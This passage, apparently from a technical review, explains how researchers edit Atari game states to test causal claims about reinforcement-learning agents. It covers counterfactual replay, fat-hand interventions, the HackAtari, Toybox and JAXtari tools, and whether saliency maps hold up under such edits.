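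Sometimes researchers cannot answer the question from recordings of ordinary play. In the maze where the floor indicates the pill's location, the floor and the location match in every such recording, so Déletang and colleagues had to create a mismatch.

Earlier work proved the do-calculus complete for the standard problem, meaning that if observational data and the graph determine a causal effect, the rules can find it. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that this no longer holds when the data are an arbitrary mixture of observational and experimental distributions. In its counterexample, the available data determine a probability uniquely, but no sequence of the rules leads to it. This could matter to someone combining old game logs with a few partial experiments, but not to someone who can set the game state and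 run the game.

### Replaying a saved game

Suppose an agent lost a life at step 500, and a researcher wants to know whether it would have survived that same game if the ball had been 30 pixels further right at step 490. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) answers such counterfactual questions about agents with the procedure used earlier for Cheryl's migraine, which starts by inferring the chance events from what happened. A researcher with a simulator can skip that inference by saving the random seed.

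Déletang and colleagues show that, without a simulator, a researcher has to make assumptions about an agent to predict what it would have done in a different game state. In their example, an unknown agent enters a room through the only open gate and takes the red reward, not the green one. The researchers wanted to know whether it would still have taken the red one if the other gate had been open. To answer this without replaying the game, they had to assume that the agent was one of two types, red-loving or green-loving, and trained an example of each. The resulting model gave a 99.2% probability that the agent would have chosen red again. That figure depends on the assumed types, and no experiment on the original agent can check it.

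For a true replay, the researcher must save everything that affects what happens next. This includes the game state, the agent's memory or stack of recent images, and the state of every random number generator. The agent may make random moves, and the emulator (the program that imitates the console) may add randomness too. Farama's *Environment Specifications*, part of the documentation for the standard Atari emulator, encourages researchers to keep the emulator's default level of randomness and report the setting. Some games need less care because they have no randomness of their own. Tosch and colleagues describe Amidar as deterministic, while their versions of Breakout and Space Invaders contain random elements.

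Even with the same seed, an intervention may change random events that it should not affect. A typical generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs one. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic. The first number decides whether person 1 catches the disease, the second sets the incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 catches it. If the researcher vaccinates person 1 and prevents the infection, the program no longer needs an incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2 instead. This may change whether person 2 falls ill, although nothing in the model connects the two people. In a game, deleting one enemy could change when all the others fire, because the program no longer draws numbers for the missing enemy's shots.

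Buffalo and colleagues call the missing property execution invariance, meaning that any chance event occurring in both runs must receive the same random number in each. They calculate each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "enemy 3, frame 200", instead of taking the next number in the sequence. Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. If a different enemy now occupies the same position, its shot could use the random number attached to the position or one attached to the enemy, and the choice determines which counterfactual is tested. A placebo edit, which uses extra random numbers but should not affect the game, is a useful check. If the replay diverges from the original, something is wrong, although a perfect match doesn't prove that every other edit is safe.

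When the random numbers fall out of step, the average over many seeds still estimates P(Y | do(S = s′)) correctly. The researcher loses the claim about the particular game and usually some precision as well. With M pairs of runs, where Y₀ is the score in the original game and Y₁ the score after the edit, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M

Suppose both scores in each pair have a standard deviation of 100. If the paired runs share their chance events and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the mean difference over M pairs is 2,000/M. If the runs are independent, it is 20,000/M, so the researcher would need ten times as many pairs for the same precision.

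## When does a change of state alter one concept and nothing else?

The Breakout simulator has no variable called "tunnel". Whether there is one is a function of the bricks. The wall in Atari Breakout has 6 rows of 18 bricks. If we count any empty column as a tunnel, then

tunnel(S) = 1 if at least one column has lost all six bricks, and 0 otherwise

Similarly, "enemy nearby" depends on the player's position, the enemies' positions and a cut-off distance that someone has to choose. Opening a tunnel in a full wall also requires choosing which of the 18 columns to empty, and that choice determines other things, such as how far the opening is from the ball.

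### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by whether they change the pixels, the game state and the semantic concepts under study.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
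| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Moving the player's character to a new position |

Which of the last two classes a change belongs to depends on the concept. For example, mirroring a frame preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "the tunnel is on the left".

The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling, where it describes an attempt to change one thing that accidentally changes other relevant things too. The table uses the term more loosely, because its last row covers every state edit that changes the concept. Suppose a researcher closes a tunnel to see whether the agent stops sending the ball there. This edit is meant to change the concept, so it is fat-handed only if it also changes something else relevant. The table has no separate row for such selective edits, although researchers need them to test whether the agent responds to tunnels at all. Semantics-preserving edits instead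 test whether the agent treats all tunnels alike.

### Four edits to a Breakout frame

In this example with invented numbers, the playing area is 144 pixels wide, and positions are measured in pixels from its left edge. The middle of the tunnel is at 20, the ball is at 100 and moving right, and the middle of the paddle is at 96.

| Edit | Tunnel | Ball | Paddle | Relations that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
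| None | 20 | 100, moving right | 96 | None |
| Shift the bricks 24 pixels right | 44 | 100, moving right | 96 | Distances from the tunnel to the ball, paddle and side walls |
| Mirror the bricks | 124 | 100, moving right | 96 | The same distances, and the ball now moves towards the tunnel |
| Mirror everything | 124 | 44, moving left | 48 | No distances between objects, but left and right swap |
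| Move the paddle | 20 | 100, moving right | 40 | Distances from the paddle to the ball, tunnel and side walls |

All four edits preserve the concept "there is a tunnel". But if the researcher wanted only to relocate the tunnel, mirroring the bricks is a fat-hand intervention, because a ball that was moving away from the opening now moves towards it. Moving the paddle doesn't change the tunnel, but it takes the paddle out from under the ball, so the agent may have to save the ball before it can aim.

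Shifting the bricks preserves the tunnel's shape but moves its opening. Atrey and colleagues treat the shift as preserving the concepts related to the tunnel, but the claim under test is that the agent hits the ball towards the opening, and an opening in a new place requires a different shot. An agent that aims should therefore change its behaviour in a predictable way. The wall also spans the playing area, so bricks that slide off one side have to reappear on the other, or the shift will open a second gap at the edge.

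Mirroring everything disturbs the fewest relations, provided that the researcher also reverses the ball's horizontal velocity. Without that reversal, the ball would be at 44 and moving right, towards the tunnel. Mirroring also reverses the correct action, so an agent that should have moved left must now move right.

### Visual causes

Chalupka and colleagues defined what it means to change one feature of an image and leave the other features alone. A feature consists of pixels, so setting it requires changing pixels, and the do-operator therefore needs an extra definition before it applies to features.

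The vertical bar mentioned earlier comes from their main example. It has an image, I, a behaviour, T, that either occurs or doesn't, and two hidden variables, H₁ and H₂, which are on or off like the results of two coin tosses. When H₁ is on, the image contains a vertical bar, a complete column of black pixels. When H₂ is on, it contains a horizontal bar, a complete row. The behaviour depends on H₁ and on whether the image contains a horizontal bar. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1 when H₁ is off and there is no horizontal bar, and that turning H₁ on adds 0.3 and a horizontal bar adds 0.5.

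| Image | Probability of T when the image occurs naturally | Probability of T when someone paints the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for the operation in the right-hand column, which replaces the image with image i and leaves the hidden variables unchanged. H₁ is then on half the time, whatever the image contains, so painting an image without a horizontal bar gives the average of 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25.

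Grouping the images by the right-hand column gives two groups, one with a horizontal bar and one without. This grouping is the causal partition, and the visual cause, C, records which group an image belongs to. Grouping by the left-hand column gives four groups, which form the observational partition. The spurious correlate, S (not the game state), distinguishes the observational groups within each causal group. Here it records whether there is a vertical bar. Together, C and the spurious correlate contain everything in the image that helps to predict the behaviour. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) uses the same two partitions but writes do(x) where Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i).

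By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, each causal group is almost always made up of whole observational groups. If two observed images give the same probability of the behaviour, painting either one will almost always have the same effect. A researcher can therefore group the images by that probability and run one experiment per group (four here) instead of one per image. Exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. For example, if H₁ and the horizontal bar each added 0.4 to the probability of the behaviour, that probability would be 0.5 for observed images with either bar alone, but 0.3 after painting the vertical bar alone and 0.7 after painting the horizontal bar alone.

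When the behaviour is the next action of a feed-forward game agent, the one-step equality makes the two partitions the same, so the theorem saves no work. The partitions can differ for later outcomes, such as losing a life, because these also depend on parts of the game state that the image doesn't show.

### Changing one feature of an image

With man(I = i), the researcher chooses a whole image. Chalupka and colleagues define do(C = c′) more strictly, as replacing the image with one where C equals c′ and the spurious correlate is unchanged. Removing the horizontal bar counts as an intervention on C only if it doesn't also remove a vertical bar.

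Even a one-pixel edit can alter two concepts, depending on which pixel it changes. Suppose an image has one horizontal and one vertical black bar that cross. Turning any pixel in the horizontal bar white breaks that bar. If the pixel is where the bars cross, the edit breaks the vertical bar too; otherwise, the vertical bar stays intact.

The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to what it changes. Chalupka and colleagues trained a network to make the smallest edit to an image that would change the behaviour. They describe keeping the edit small as a heuristic for leaving other features alone. In a version of the bars experiment, almost 40% of the network's edits initially failed to change the behaviour. After 20 rounds of testing the edits and retraining the network on the results, about 6% failed, and the network had learned to change the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one.

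### Concepts that cannot change alone

The same rule applies to game state. To change one concept, the researcher needs a state in which that concept has the desired value and every other relevant concept keeps its old one, but such a state may not exist.

Moving one of the five enemies in Amidar can change its distance from the player and from the other four enemies. It may also change which enemy is nearest, how many are within reach, and which direction the danger comes from. Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer to the player and farther away to test a claim about nearness. Sliding an enemy along the corridor it shares with the player keeps its direction from the player constant but still changes its distances from the other enemies.

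Sometimes simple arithmetic makes a separate change impossible. In the Breakout example, the horizontal offsets satisfy

(ball − tunnel) = (ball − paddle) + (paddle − tunnel)

or 80 = 4 + 76. If one offset changes, at least one of the others must change too, so no experiment can vary the ball's offset from the tunnel while holding both offsets from the paddle constant. The researcher has to choose which of them to disturb.

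Whether a change can alter one concept alone also depends on the starting state. Opening a tunnel in a full wall necessarily lowers the brick count by six. In a damaged wall, the researcher can move the six bricks into gaps elsewhere and keep the count the same.

Whether a change alters "nothing else" also depends on the variables we use to describe the frame. We could use the positions of the ball and the tunnel, or the ball's position and its offset from the tunnel. Both descriptions contain the same information, but moving the ball "with everything else fixed" leaves the tunnel in place under the first and moves it along with the ball under the second. The network may respond to offsets even though the simulator stores positions. *Green and grue causal variables* develops a general result of this kind, in which two sets of variables describe one causal system equally well, suggesting that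 neither set is the correct one.

### Ambiguous manipulation

An older problem from medicine shows what happens when a researcher sets a high-level variable without specifying the details. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider a hypothetical study of total cholesterol, which combines HDL, a kind that protects against heart disease, and LDL, a kind that causes it. Each can be low or high. These are their invented probabilities of heart disease:

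| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium leads to a probability of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol it raises. The overall rate is about 0.48 at the example's population frequencies, so the treatment could help or harm. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single figure, which would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines therefore recommend reporting the whole range, putting probabilities on the possible mixtures, or answering "can't tell".

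They also describe a version in which both routes to medium cholesterol give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. The effect on heart disease is then clear, but the effect on a second disease, which depends only on HDL, remains ambiguous. So whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on which outcome is being considered.

Tunnels may be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an agent sends its next shot into the opening 80% of the time when the tunnel is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right. Testing both sides equally gives an average of 45%, which describes neither case, while testing only the left suggests a general skill that the agent has only on that side. Tunnels on either side might still have the same effect on a different outcome, such as the network's value estimate.

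Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses a proposal that setting a variable is well defined only if every way of setting it leads to the same outcome. Dong objects that results can differ for more than one reason: the variable may combine things with different effects, as total cholesterol does, or one of the interventions may have affected the outcome other than through the variable. Likewise, if two ways of opening a tunnel in a game give different results, the agent may treat the two tunnels differently, or one edit may have changed something else, such as the score.

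Holding one component constant doesn't isolate the effect of the high-level variable. If HDL is fixed, changing total cholesterol just means changing LDL. Similarly, a researcher who always opens the leftmost column tests only that column. Dong would replace a variable like this with its components if the ambiguity is serious, but accepts some ambiguity for the sake of a simpler variable that covers more cases. Pearl is less concerned about such variables in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, where he treats manipulations as convenient ways of investigating nature and holds that causal relations exist independently of them. Dong thinks Pearl underestimates the difficulty, since even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol would leave the mixture of HDL and LDL unspecified.

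Definitions can be ambiguous too. One researcher may measure nearness in a straight line and another along the corridors of the maze. Moving an enemy to the other side of a wall could make it "near" by the first definition and "far" by the second, so the two researchers would be testing different concepts.

### Can a tunnel cause anything?

Some philosophers have asked whether anyone can intervene on a higher-level variable. On James Woodward's account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, and the intervention must affect Y only through X. Michael Baumgartner argued that this requirement rules out causation by mental properties if they depend on physical properties without being identical to them. *The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard, 2023) extends the argument to every object made of parts.

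For Breakout, the argument's first premise is that the bricks affect, by way of the image, how the paddle moves. Opening a tunnel requires changing bricks, so it affects the paddle through the bricks as well as through the tunnel. A proper intervention on the tunnel would have to hold the bricks constant, which is impossible. The conclusion is that the tunnel has no effect on the paddle.

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward replies that such arguments hold the wrong things constant. He develops the point in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), arguing that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes the lower-level variables that realise it, and that these are not confounders. A score that changed at the same time as the tunnel would be a rival explanation for the tunnel's effect, but the missing bricks are not, because they make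 up the tunnel.

Blanchard thinks that too many things qualify as causes under this reply. In his example, a court convicts a defendant only if all three judges vote to convict. The first judge becomes nervous whenever she votes to convict, without knowing the verdict. Some ways of changing the verdict involve changing her vote, and those also change whether she is nervous. On Woodward's revised account, the verdict is therefore a cause of her nervousness, although only her vote affects it.

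One possible repair requires every change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. The verdict fails this test because the other judges can change it without affecting her nerves. Blanchard rejects the requirement because it would also exclude ordinary causes. For example, a gunshot that kills someone would not count as a cause of the death, since gunshots are not always fatal. Thomas Polger and colleagues suggest that a causal model should contain only variables that can be set independently, so a model could include the tunnel or its bricks but not both. Blanchard argues that their proposal also either rules out causation by wholes or attributes the effects of parts to wholes.

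The judge poses a more serious problem for an experimenter than Baumgartner's argument does. A network might respond only to the lowest brick in a column. Restoring that brick would close the tunnel and change the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter might attribute the change to the tunnel when only the brick caused it.

### Designing the edit

A researcher can guard against this by matching the states being compared. For example, the researcher can delete one brick from each of the six rows of a full wall, so that the gaps line up in one column in the test state and are in six different columns in the control state. Bricks in the same row are worth the same number of points, so the two states can have the same score as well as the same brick count, ball and paddle. The researcher then records how often the next shot from each state reaches the column that is open in the test state. An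 agent that hits the ball there out of habit should do so in both states.

A further comparison tests whether the agent responds to an open tunnel or to something that looks like one. The researcher starts with the open tunnel, restores one of its six bricks, and deletes another brick elsewhere in the same row to keep the count constant. Doing this separately for each row gives six blocked columns that look much like the tunnel but don't let the ball through. If only restoring the lowest brick changes the agent's behavior, the agent is probably responding to that brick. If it behaves the same way whichever brick is restored, it may be responding to a dark vertical stripe.

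The researcher should then repeat the comparison with tunnels in other columns and with different damage to the rest of the wall. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to score such a set of edits. The method takes a high-level setting, such as "tunnel present", samples low-level states that realise it, and measures how far each outcome is from what the high-level explanation predicts. The paper tested more than 30 measures on ten systems, using correct explanations and deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished correct explanations from broken ones, and only when the tests also changed variables that the explanation left out. In Breakout, this would mean also changing something supposedly irrelevant, such as the displayed score, and checking that the prediction about the tunnel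 still holds. The paper's own measure stabilised with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

An average over all the edits can hide a consistent failure. If the prediction fails for every tunnel in the three rightmost columns and holds in the other 15 columns, the average failure rate is only 17%. A report should therefore give the results for each column alongside the average, and list what else each edit changed, including brick counts, distances, directions and the score. Readers can then check whether one of those changes explains the result better than the tunnel does.

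## How is a state change made in a simulator?

To delete a brick from Breakout, a researcher has to change the part of the simulator that records it. The standard Atari emulator runs the original game program, which keeps its variables in 128 unlabelled bytes of memory. Some researchers have rewritten games so that every variable has a name. Others have worked out what individual bytes store and overwrite those. The newest tool, from 2026, is a set of rewritten games whose rules and graphics are as easy to replace as their state.

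### Rewritten games: Intervenidar and Toybox

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces Intervenidar, a rewritten version of the maze game Amidar. The player scores by covering segments of track while avoiding five enemies. A researcher can mark any of the 88 segments as already covered, add segments, remove enemies, and move the player or an enemy at any point in the game. Witty and colleagues distinguish existential edits, which add or remove an object, from parameterized edits, which change a value such as an object's position.

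They describe Intervenidar as closely mimicking the original, but give no figures for its speed or for how well its scores match. Their experiments compare edited games with unedited ones inside Intervenidar, so a flaw in the copy would usually affect both. The flaw would matter more to anyone applying the results to the original game.

Two of the same researchers later built Toybox, which covers Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Each game keeps its data in two parts. "Config" holds what normally stays fixed once a game starts, such as the type of enemy, and "State" holds what can change from frame to frame. A researcher pauses the game, exports the state, edits it and resumes play from it.

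Tosch and colleagues measured speed on a laptop, both directly and through Gym, the usual Python interface for training agents. The figures are in thousands of frames per second.

| Game | Original, direct | Toybox, direct | Original, through Gym | Toybox, through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

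Toybox runs Breakout about four times as fast as the original when used directly, but only about twice as fast through Gym, where the interface takes up most of the time.

Toybox is not a perfect copy, so the same sequence of actions does not produce identical frames in both versions. The researchers lacked the source code and had few written descriptions of the games, some of which were wrong. Atari's manual for Breakout, for example, mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist.

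They therefore compared how well agents learn in the two versions. For each game, they trained agents with three algorithms, using ten random seeds for each algorithm, then had every agent play 30 games. Agents reached similar scores in the two versions of Breakout and Amidar, and the rankings were roughly the same. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

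This is good evidence that the two versions are about equally hard to learn, but it doesn't show whether a given state leads to the same next state in both, which matters more when an experimenter edits one state and watches what follows. Tosch and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to match the originals "bug-for-bug". Python compatibility may also be a problem. Toybox's developers have confirmed that it works with Python 3.6 and 3.7, but warn that libraries it relies on may break with some versions.

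### Editing the original memory: HackAtari

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) keeps the original program and overwrites bytes of its memory as it runs. This requires a map from bytes to objects, which earlier projects had largely worked out. Anyone can extend the map by trial and error. JAXAtari includes a script that highlights which of the 128 bytes of memory change at each step. The script described in OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* lets a person pause a game, type a new value into one byte and see what happens.

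In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Bytes 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive side by side. The first release offered 50 such variations across 16 games.

Pong shows why the map has to be right. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and the program controls the left-hand one, the enemy, which normally follows the ball. HackAtari's LazyEnemy edit makes the enemy stand still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. Two bytes, 21 and 50, contain the enemy's position. The program doesn't use byte 50 to move the paddle and overwrites any new value at the next step, so the edit has to go into byte 21. It works like this:

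1. Record the positions of the ball and the enemy.
2. Let the program run for one step, then read the ball's position again.
3. If the ball has moved right, it is heading for the agent. Overwrite byte 21 with the position the enemy had when it hit the ball.
4. If the ball has moved left, leave byte 21 alone, so that the enemy follows the ball as usual.
5. Repeat at every step.

Suppose the enemy returns the ball at height 80. The program then moves the enemy to 82 to follow the ball, and HackAtari puts it back at 80.

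With no edits applied, the emulator runs the original game, so there is no need to check that a copy matches it. Edited games run at roughly the emulator's normal speed, since overwriting a few bytes takes little work. Recolouring the finished image is much slower, and Delfosse and colleagues recommend it for testing agents but not for training them.

However, the rest of the program runs unchanged, which can produce situations nobody intended. HackAtari's *Modifications* notes that stray projectiles can still kill the player in Seaquest after an edit has disabled all the enemies, and that the developers have found no fix. In River Raid, straightening the river doesn't move the places where objects appear, so some objects may be out of reach.

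Memory editing is also limited to what the memory contains. The ladder positions in Kangaroo, a climbing game, are not stored there, so HackAtari can't move the ladders.

### Replaceable rules: JAXtari

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a program at once on a graphics processor. In each game, one function takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the observation and the reward. The state includes the key used to generate random numbers. A researcher can save a game by keeping a copy of the state, and intervene by changing a value in it between calls to the function.

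Researchers can also package an edit as a plug-in. An internal modification replaces rules, constants or pictures before the game starts. A post-step modification changes the state after every step. Either kind can remove the monkeys from the game Kangaroo. An internal modification replaces the function that controls them with one that does nothing, while a post-step modification deletes them after each step. LazyEnemy is a ready-made modification, so a researcher only has to name it when creating the game.

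On one graphics processor, each of the 15 games in the benchmark ran at a million steps per second or more. The fastest versions of the original emulator reached at most 360,000 on a server with 128 processor cores. Games that drew images ran about five times as fast as on those emulators. These ratios partly reflect the different hardware, but they show the speedup a laboratory can expect. Testing the trained agents on all the modified games took two hours of processor time.

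The developers checked the copies using two language-model agents and human players. The first agent extracted a game's rules from manuals and official documentation. The second looked for rules missing from the code and for code that matched no documented rule. People then compared the doubtful cases with the original game. In Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo from 15 blocks and can reverse a row of moving ice at the cost of one block. The second agent flagged code that made reversals free once the igloo was complete. A person checked the original and found the same undocumented rule.

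The developers also trained agents on both versions of the 15 games, with three random seeds each. The learning curves had similar shapes, and final scores were of the same order of magnitude, though one score could still be several times the other. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that timing, collisions and rare events may differ from the originals. They also warn that small differences between simulators can stop an agent trained in one from playing well in the other. A researcher who uses a rewritten game should therefore train the agent in that same version. Otherwise, a poor result after an edit may come from the change of simulator rather than the edit.

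### Which kind of change is it?

All these tools can make more than one kind of change.

| Edit | Tool | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a track segment as covered | Intervenidar | State intervention |
| Launch the Breakout ball at a new angle | Toybox | State intervention |
| Start Ms. Pac-Man with 15 pellets left | HackAtari | State intervention |
| Make Amidar's enemies chase the player | Toybox | Dynamics change |
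| Keep the Pong enemy still after its shot | HackAtari, JAXtari | Dynamics change |
| Pull the Breakout ball downwards | HackAtari, JAXtari | Dynamics change |
| Turn all the Freeway cars black | HackAtari, JAXtari | Renderer change |
| Draw Kangaroo's ladders as ropes | JAXtari | Renderer change |
| Turn coconuts into larger fireballs | JAXtari | Renderer and dynamics change |

The effect of an edit matters, not where the researcher makes it. The game's memory stores the colours of the Freeway cars, but changing them affects only the picture. The fireball edit changes both the picture and the object's size, so the player may have to dodge it differently.

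How long an edit lasts also matters. Overwriting byte 21 once in Pong is a state intervention, after which the enemy goes back to following the ball. Overwriting it whenever the ball heads for the agent replaces the rule for how the enemy moves. The effect of a single edit may be too brief to reveal much. In an earlier version of the JAXtari code, published as JAXAtari, the enemy moves 2 pixels towards the ball's height in seven of every eight frames. If the ball stayed at the same height, an enemy moved 42 pixels away from it would return in about 24 frames, and an agent that acts every fourth frame would make only six decisions in that time.

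HackAtari and JAXtari can also change the reward. This affects training, but it has no effect on an agent that has stopped learning and receives only images.

### A protocol for one experiment

The following steps work with any of these tools.

1. Let the trained agent play, and stop at a chosen frame. Save the game state, the state of every random number generator, and the agent's frame stack or memory.
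2. Reload everything without an edit and run the game again. If it doesn't repeat exactly, the saved copy is missing something.
3. Load a second copy and make the edit.
4. Check that the edited state is valid. Objects should not overlap, values should be within their normal ranges, and variables that the rules require to agree should do so. Run one step to confirm that the edit lasts, then reload.
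5. Draw the new image with the game's own rendering function and confirm that the network's input has changed.
6. Record the network's immediate response in both copies, using action probabilities or Q-values if possible, since these can change even when the chosen action does not.
7. Run both copies forward for a fixed time with matching random numbers, and record an outcome chosen in advance, such as which column the next shot reaches.
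8. Repeat from many starting states and with several random seeds, then compare the edited games with their unedited controls.

In step 5, an edit to the original program's memory appears only when the program next draws the screen, so the control has to advance by a frame too. Some edits never change the image. For example, HackAtari's "hidden enemy" edit for Pong removes the enemy only from a list of detected objects, so it does not affect an agent that receives the pixels.

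For step 8, neighbouring frames of one game are too alike to count as separate tests. Witty and colleagues took some of their starting states 100 steps apart, from games played by people and by other agents. In their Breakout tests, Tosch and colleagues ran 30 trials per condition, each with one life and a time limit equivalent to four minutes of human play. An agent that ran out of time failed the trial, so a report should count those failures separately from lost lives.

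### Edits that the game undoes

In Amidar, a lookup table sets an enemy's position at each time step, so a displaced enemy returns to its route one step later. Witty and colleagues avoided this by moving one enemy n steps along its path, with n between 1 and 20. At time t, the enemy is at path[t + n] instead of path[t], and it continues normally from there.

This method can only put an enemy somewhere on its own route. To put it anywhere else, the researcher has to replace the table with a rule. In Toybox, this can mean deleting all five enemies from Config and adding five that chase the player. An experiment on nearness should then also use chasing enemies in the control, but start them farther away. Otherwise, the researcher can't separate the effect of distance from that of the new rule.

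Games written for research can undo edits too. The JAXAtari version of Pong has 14 state variables, including the vertical position of the agent's paddle and a "buffer" that delays its movement. At each step, the game sets the paddle's position to the buffer's value. If both are 96 and the researcher changes only the position to 150, the paddle appears at 150 for one frame and then returns to 96. Changing both makes the move last.

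Similarly, moving the ball during the first 60 steps after each point has no lasting effect, because the game keeps returning it to the centre. Advancing the step counter would release the ball, but the same counter controls when the paddles move. The simplest solution is to wait until the 60 steps have passed.

### The frames from before the edit

After an edit, the frame stack still contains images from before it. Suppose the ball moves 2 pixels to the right per frame and the stack keeps every fourth frame, so the ball's positions are 16, 24, 32 and 40. If the researcher moves the ball from 40 to 70 and redraws only the newest frame, the positions become 16, 24, 32 and 70. The last gap is 38 pixels instead of 8, so the ball appears to have moved almost five times as fast. If preprocessing also merges the new frame with the one before it, the network may receive an image with two balls.

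The researcher can avoid this by redrawing the whole stack from states in which the ball is 30 pixels farther right, at 46, 54, 62 and 70. Each earlier state has to be valid too, because the shifted path might run through a brick. Alternatively, the researcher can replay the agent's recorded actions until the stack contains only new frames. This takes 16 frames, during which the ball moves another 32 pixels, so the edit has to allow for that. Witty and colleagues made all their edits before the game began, which avoids the problem but rules out testing a particular moment mid-game.

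For an agent with memory, redrawing the last four frames isn't enough, because its memory may depend on everything since the game began. The researcher can clear the memory and run the network through a redrawn history, or start a new game with the edit already in place. Some experiments keep the old memory on purpose, as when Déletang and colleagues pushed their agent to the opposite wall to see whether it remembered the cue. In other experiments, it helps to add a second control, an equally abrupt change that leaves the concept alone, to measure how much of the response comes from the abruptness.

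### Variables that normally go together

An edit may also break a rule that links two variables. When Breakout is played normally, removing one of the wall's 18 columns of bricks adds 24 points to the score. If a researcher deletes a column directly, the score stays the same, and the network receives a combination of bricks and score that normal play would not produce. Adding the 24 points restores the link but changes the displayed score as well as the wall. The researcher can test both versions to see whether the score makes a difference.

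Some links affect how the game continues. In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins. If a tester changes the agent's score from 5 to 20 to see whether the agent responds to the displayed number, the agent then needs only one more point to win. The edited game may therefore be much shorter than its control.

A state change may deliberately break a link between objects in the game. In Pong, the enemy paddle normally follows the ball, so its position is a good guide to where the ball is. LazyEnemy breaks that link while the ball and the agent's paddle still follow their usual rules. The validity check in step 4 should therefore reject states from which the game can't continue properly, but not states that merely look unusual.

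## Do saliency maps hold up when the game state is changed?

If a highlighted region on a saliency map shows that an agent has learned about tunnels, a researcher should be able to move the tunnel in the game and predict the new map. Atrey and colleagues tested such predictions in Toybox, with one experiment in Breakout and two in Amidar. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. That conclusion is sound, but some of their published figures contradict their text, and a failed prediction has more than one possible explanation.

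### Turning a heat map into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concept set X} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel claim, X is the bricks, R is the identification of a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle so that the ball goes there. Only the part about X comes from the saliency map. R concerns activity inside the network and B concerns play over many frames, so each needs its own evidence.

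Because a trained network's weights are fixed, Atrey and colleagues argue that the relationship between what the network has learned and its saliency should stay the same when the game state changes. In the test, the researcher edits the part of the state that X belongs to, makes a new saliency map, and compares the saliency on X before and after. A similar pattern counts as stronger evidence that the agent has learned R.

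An object's saliency was the average value of the map over a rectangle centred on the object's position, as stored in Toybox. The rectangle was 7 by 7 pixels for an enemy and 25 by 15 for the displayed score.

They trained an agent for each game with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. Training ran for 40 million iterations with default settings. They call the choice of model arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method. The results therefore describe these agents, not A2C agents in general.

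Each experiment used Jacobian, perturbation and object maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen explain in *saliency_maps*, the code for the experiments, that the program makes the perturbation maps first, saves the agent's actions, and reuses them for the other two kinds. Because all three sets of maps describe the same play, they are not independent repetitions.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The Breakout experiment began with a frame in which saliency was high around a gap in the bricks. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks alone, then the bricks, ball and paddle together. They also slid the bricks sideways by various distances. The paddle was on the right in the original frame, so they repeated the slide with the ball and paddle at the far left.

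They expected the saliency on the tunnel to stay nearly the same. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and neither mirrored frame reproduced the original pattern. They concluded that saliency depends heavily on location, so a rise in a region's saliency after a tunnel forms there doesn't show that the tunnel caused it.

This is good evidence that the network doesn't respond the same way to every tunnel, although it comes from a single starting frame, with no reported statistical test. But the last step in the hypothesis is the ball going into the tunnel, and the experiment didn't record where the ball went. An agent with a lopsided saliency map might still hit balls into tunnels on both sides.

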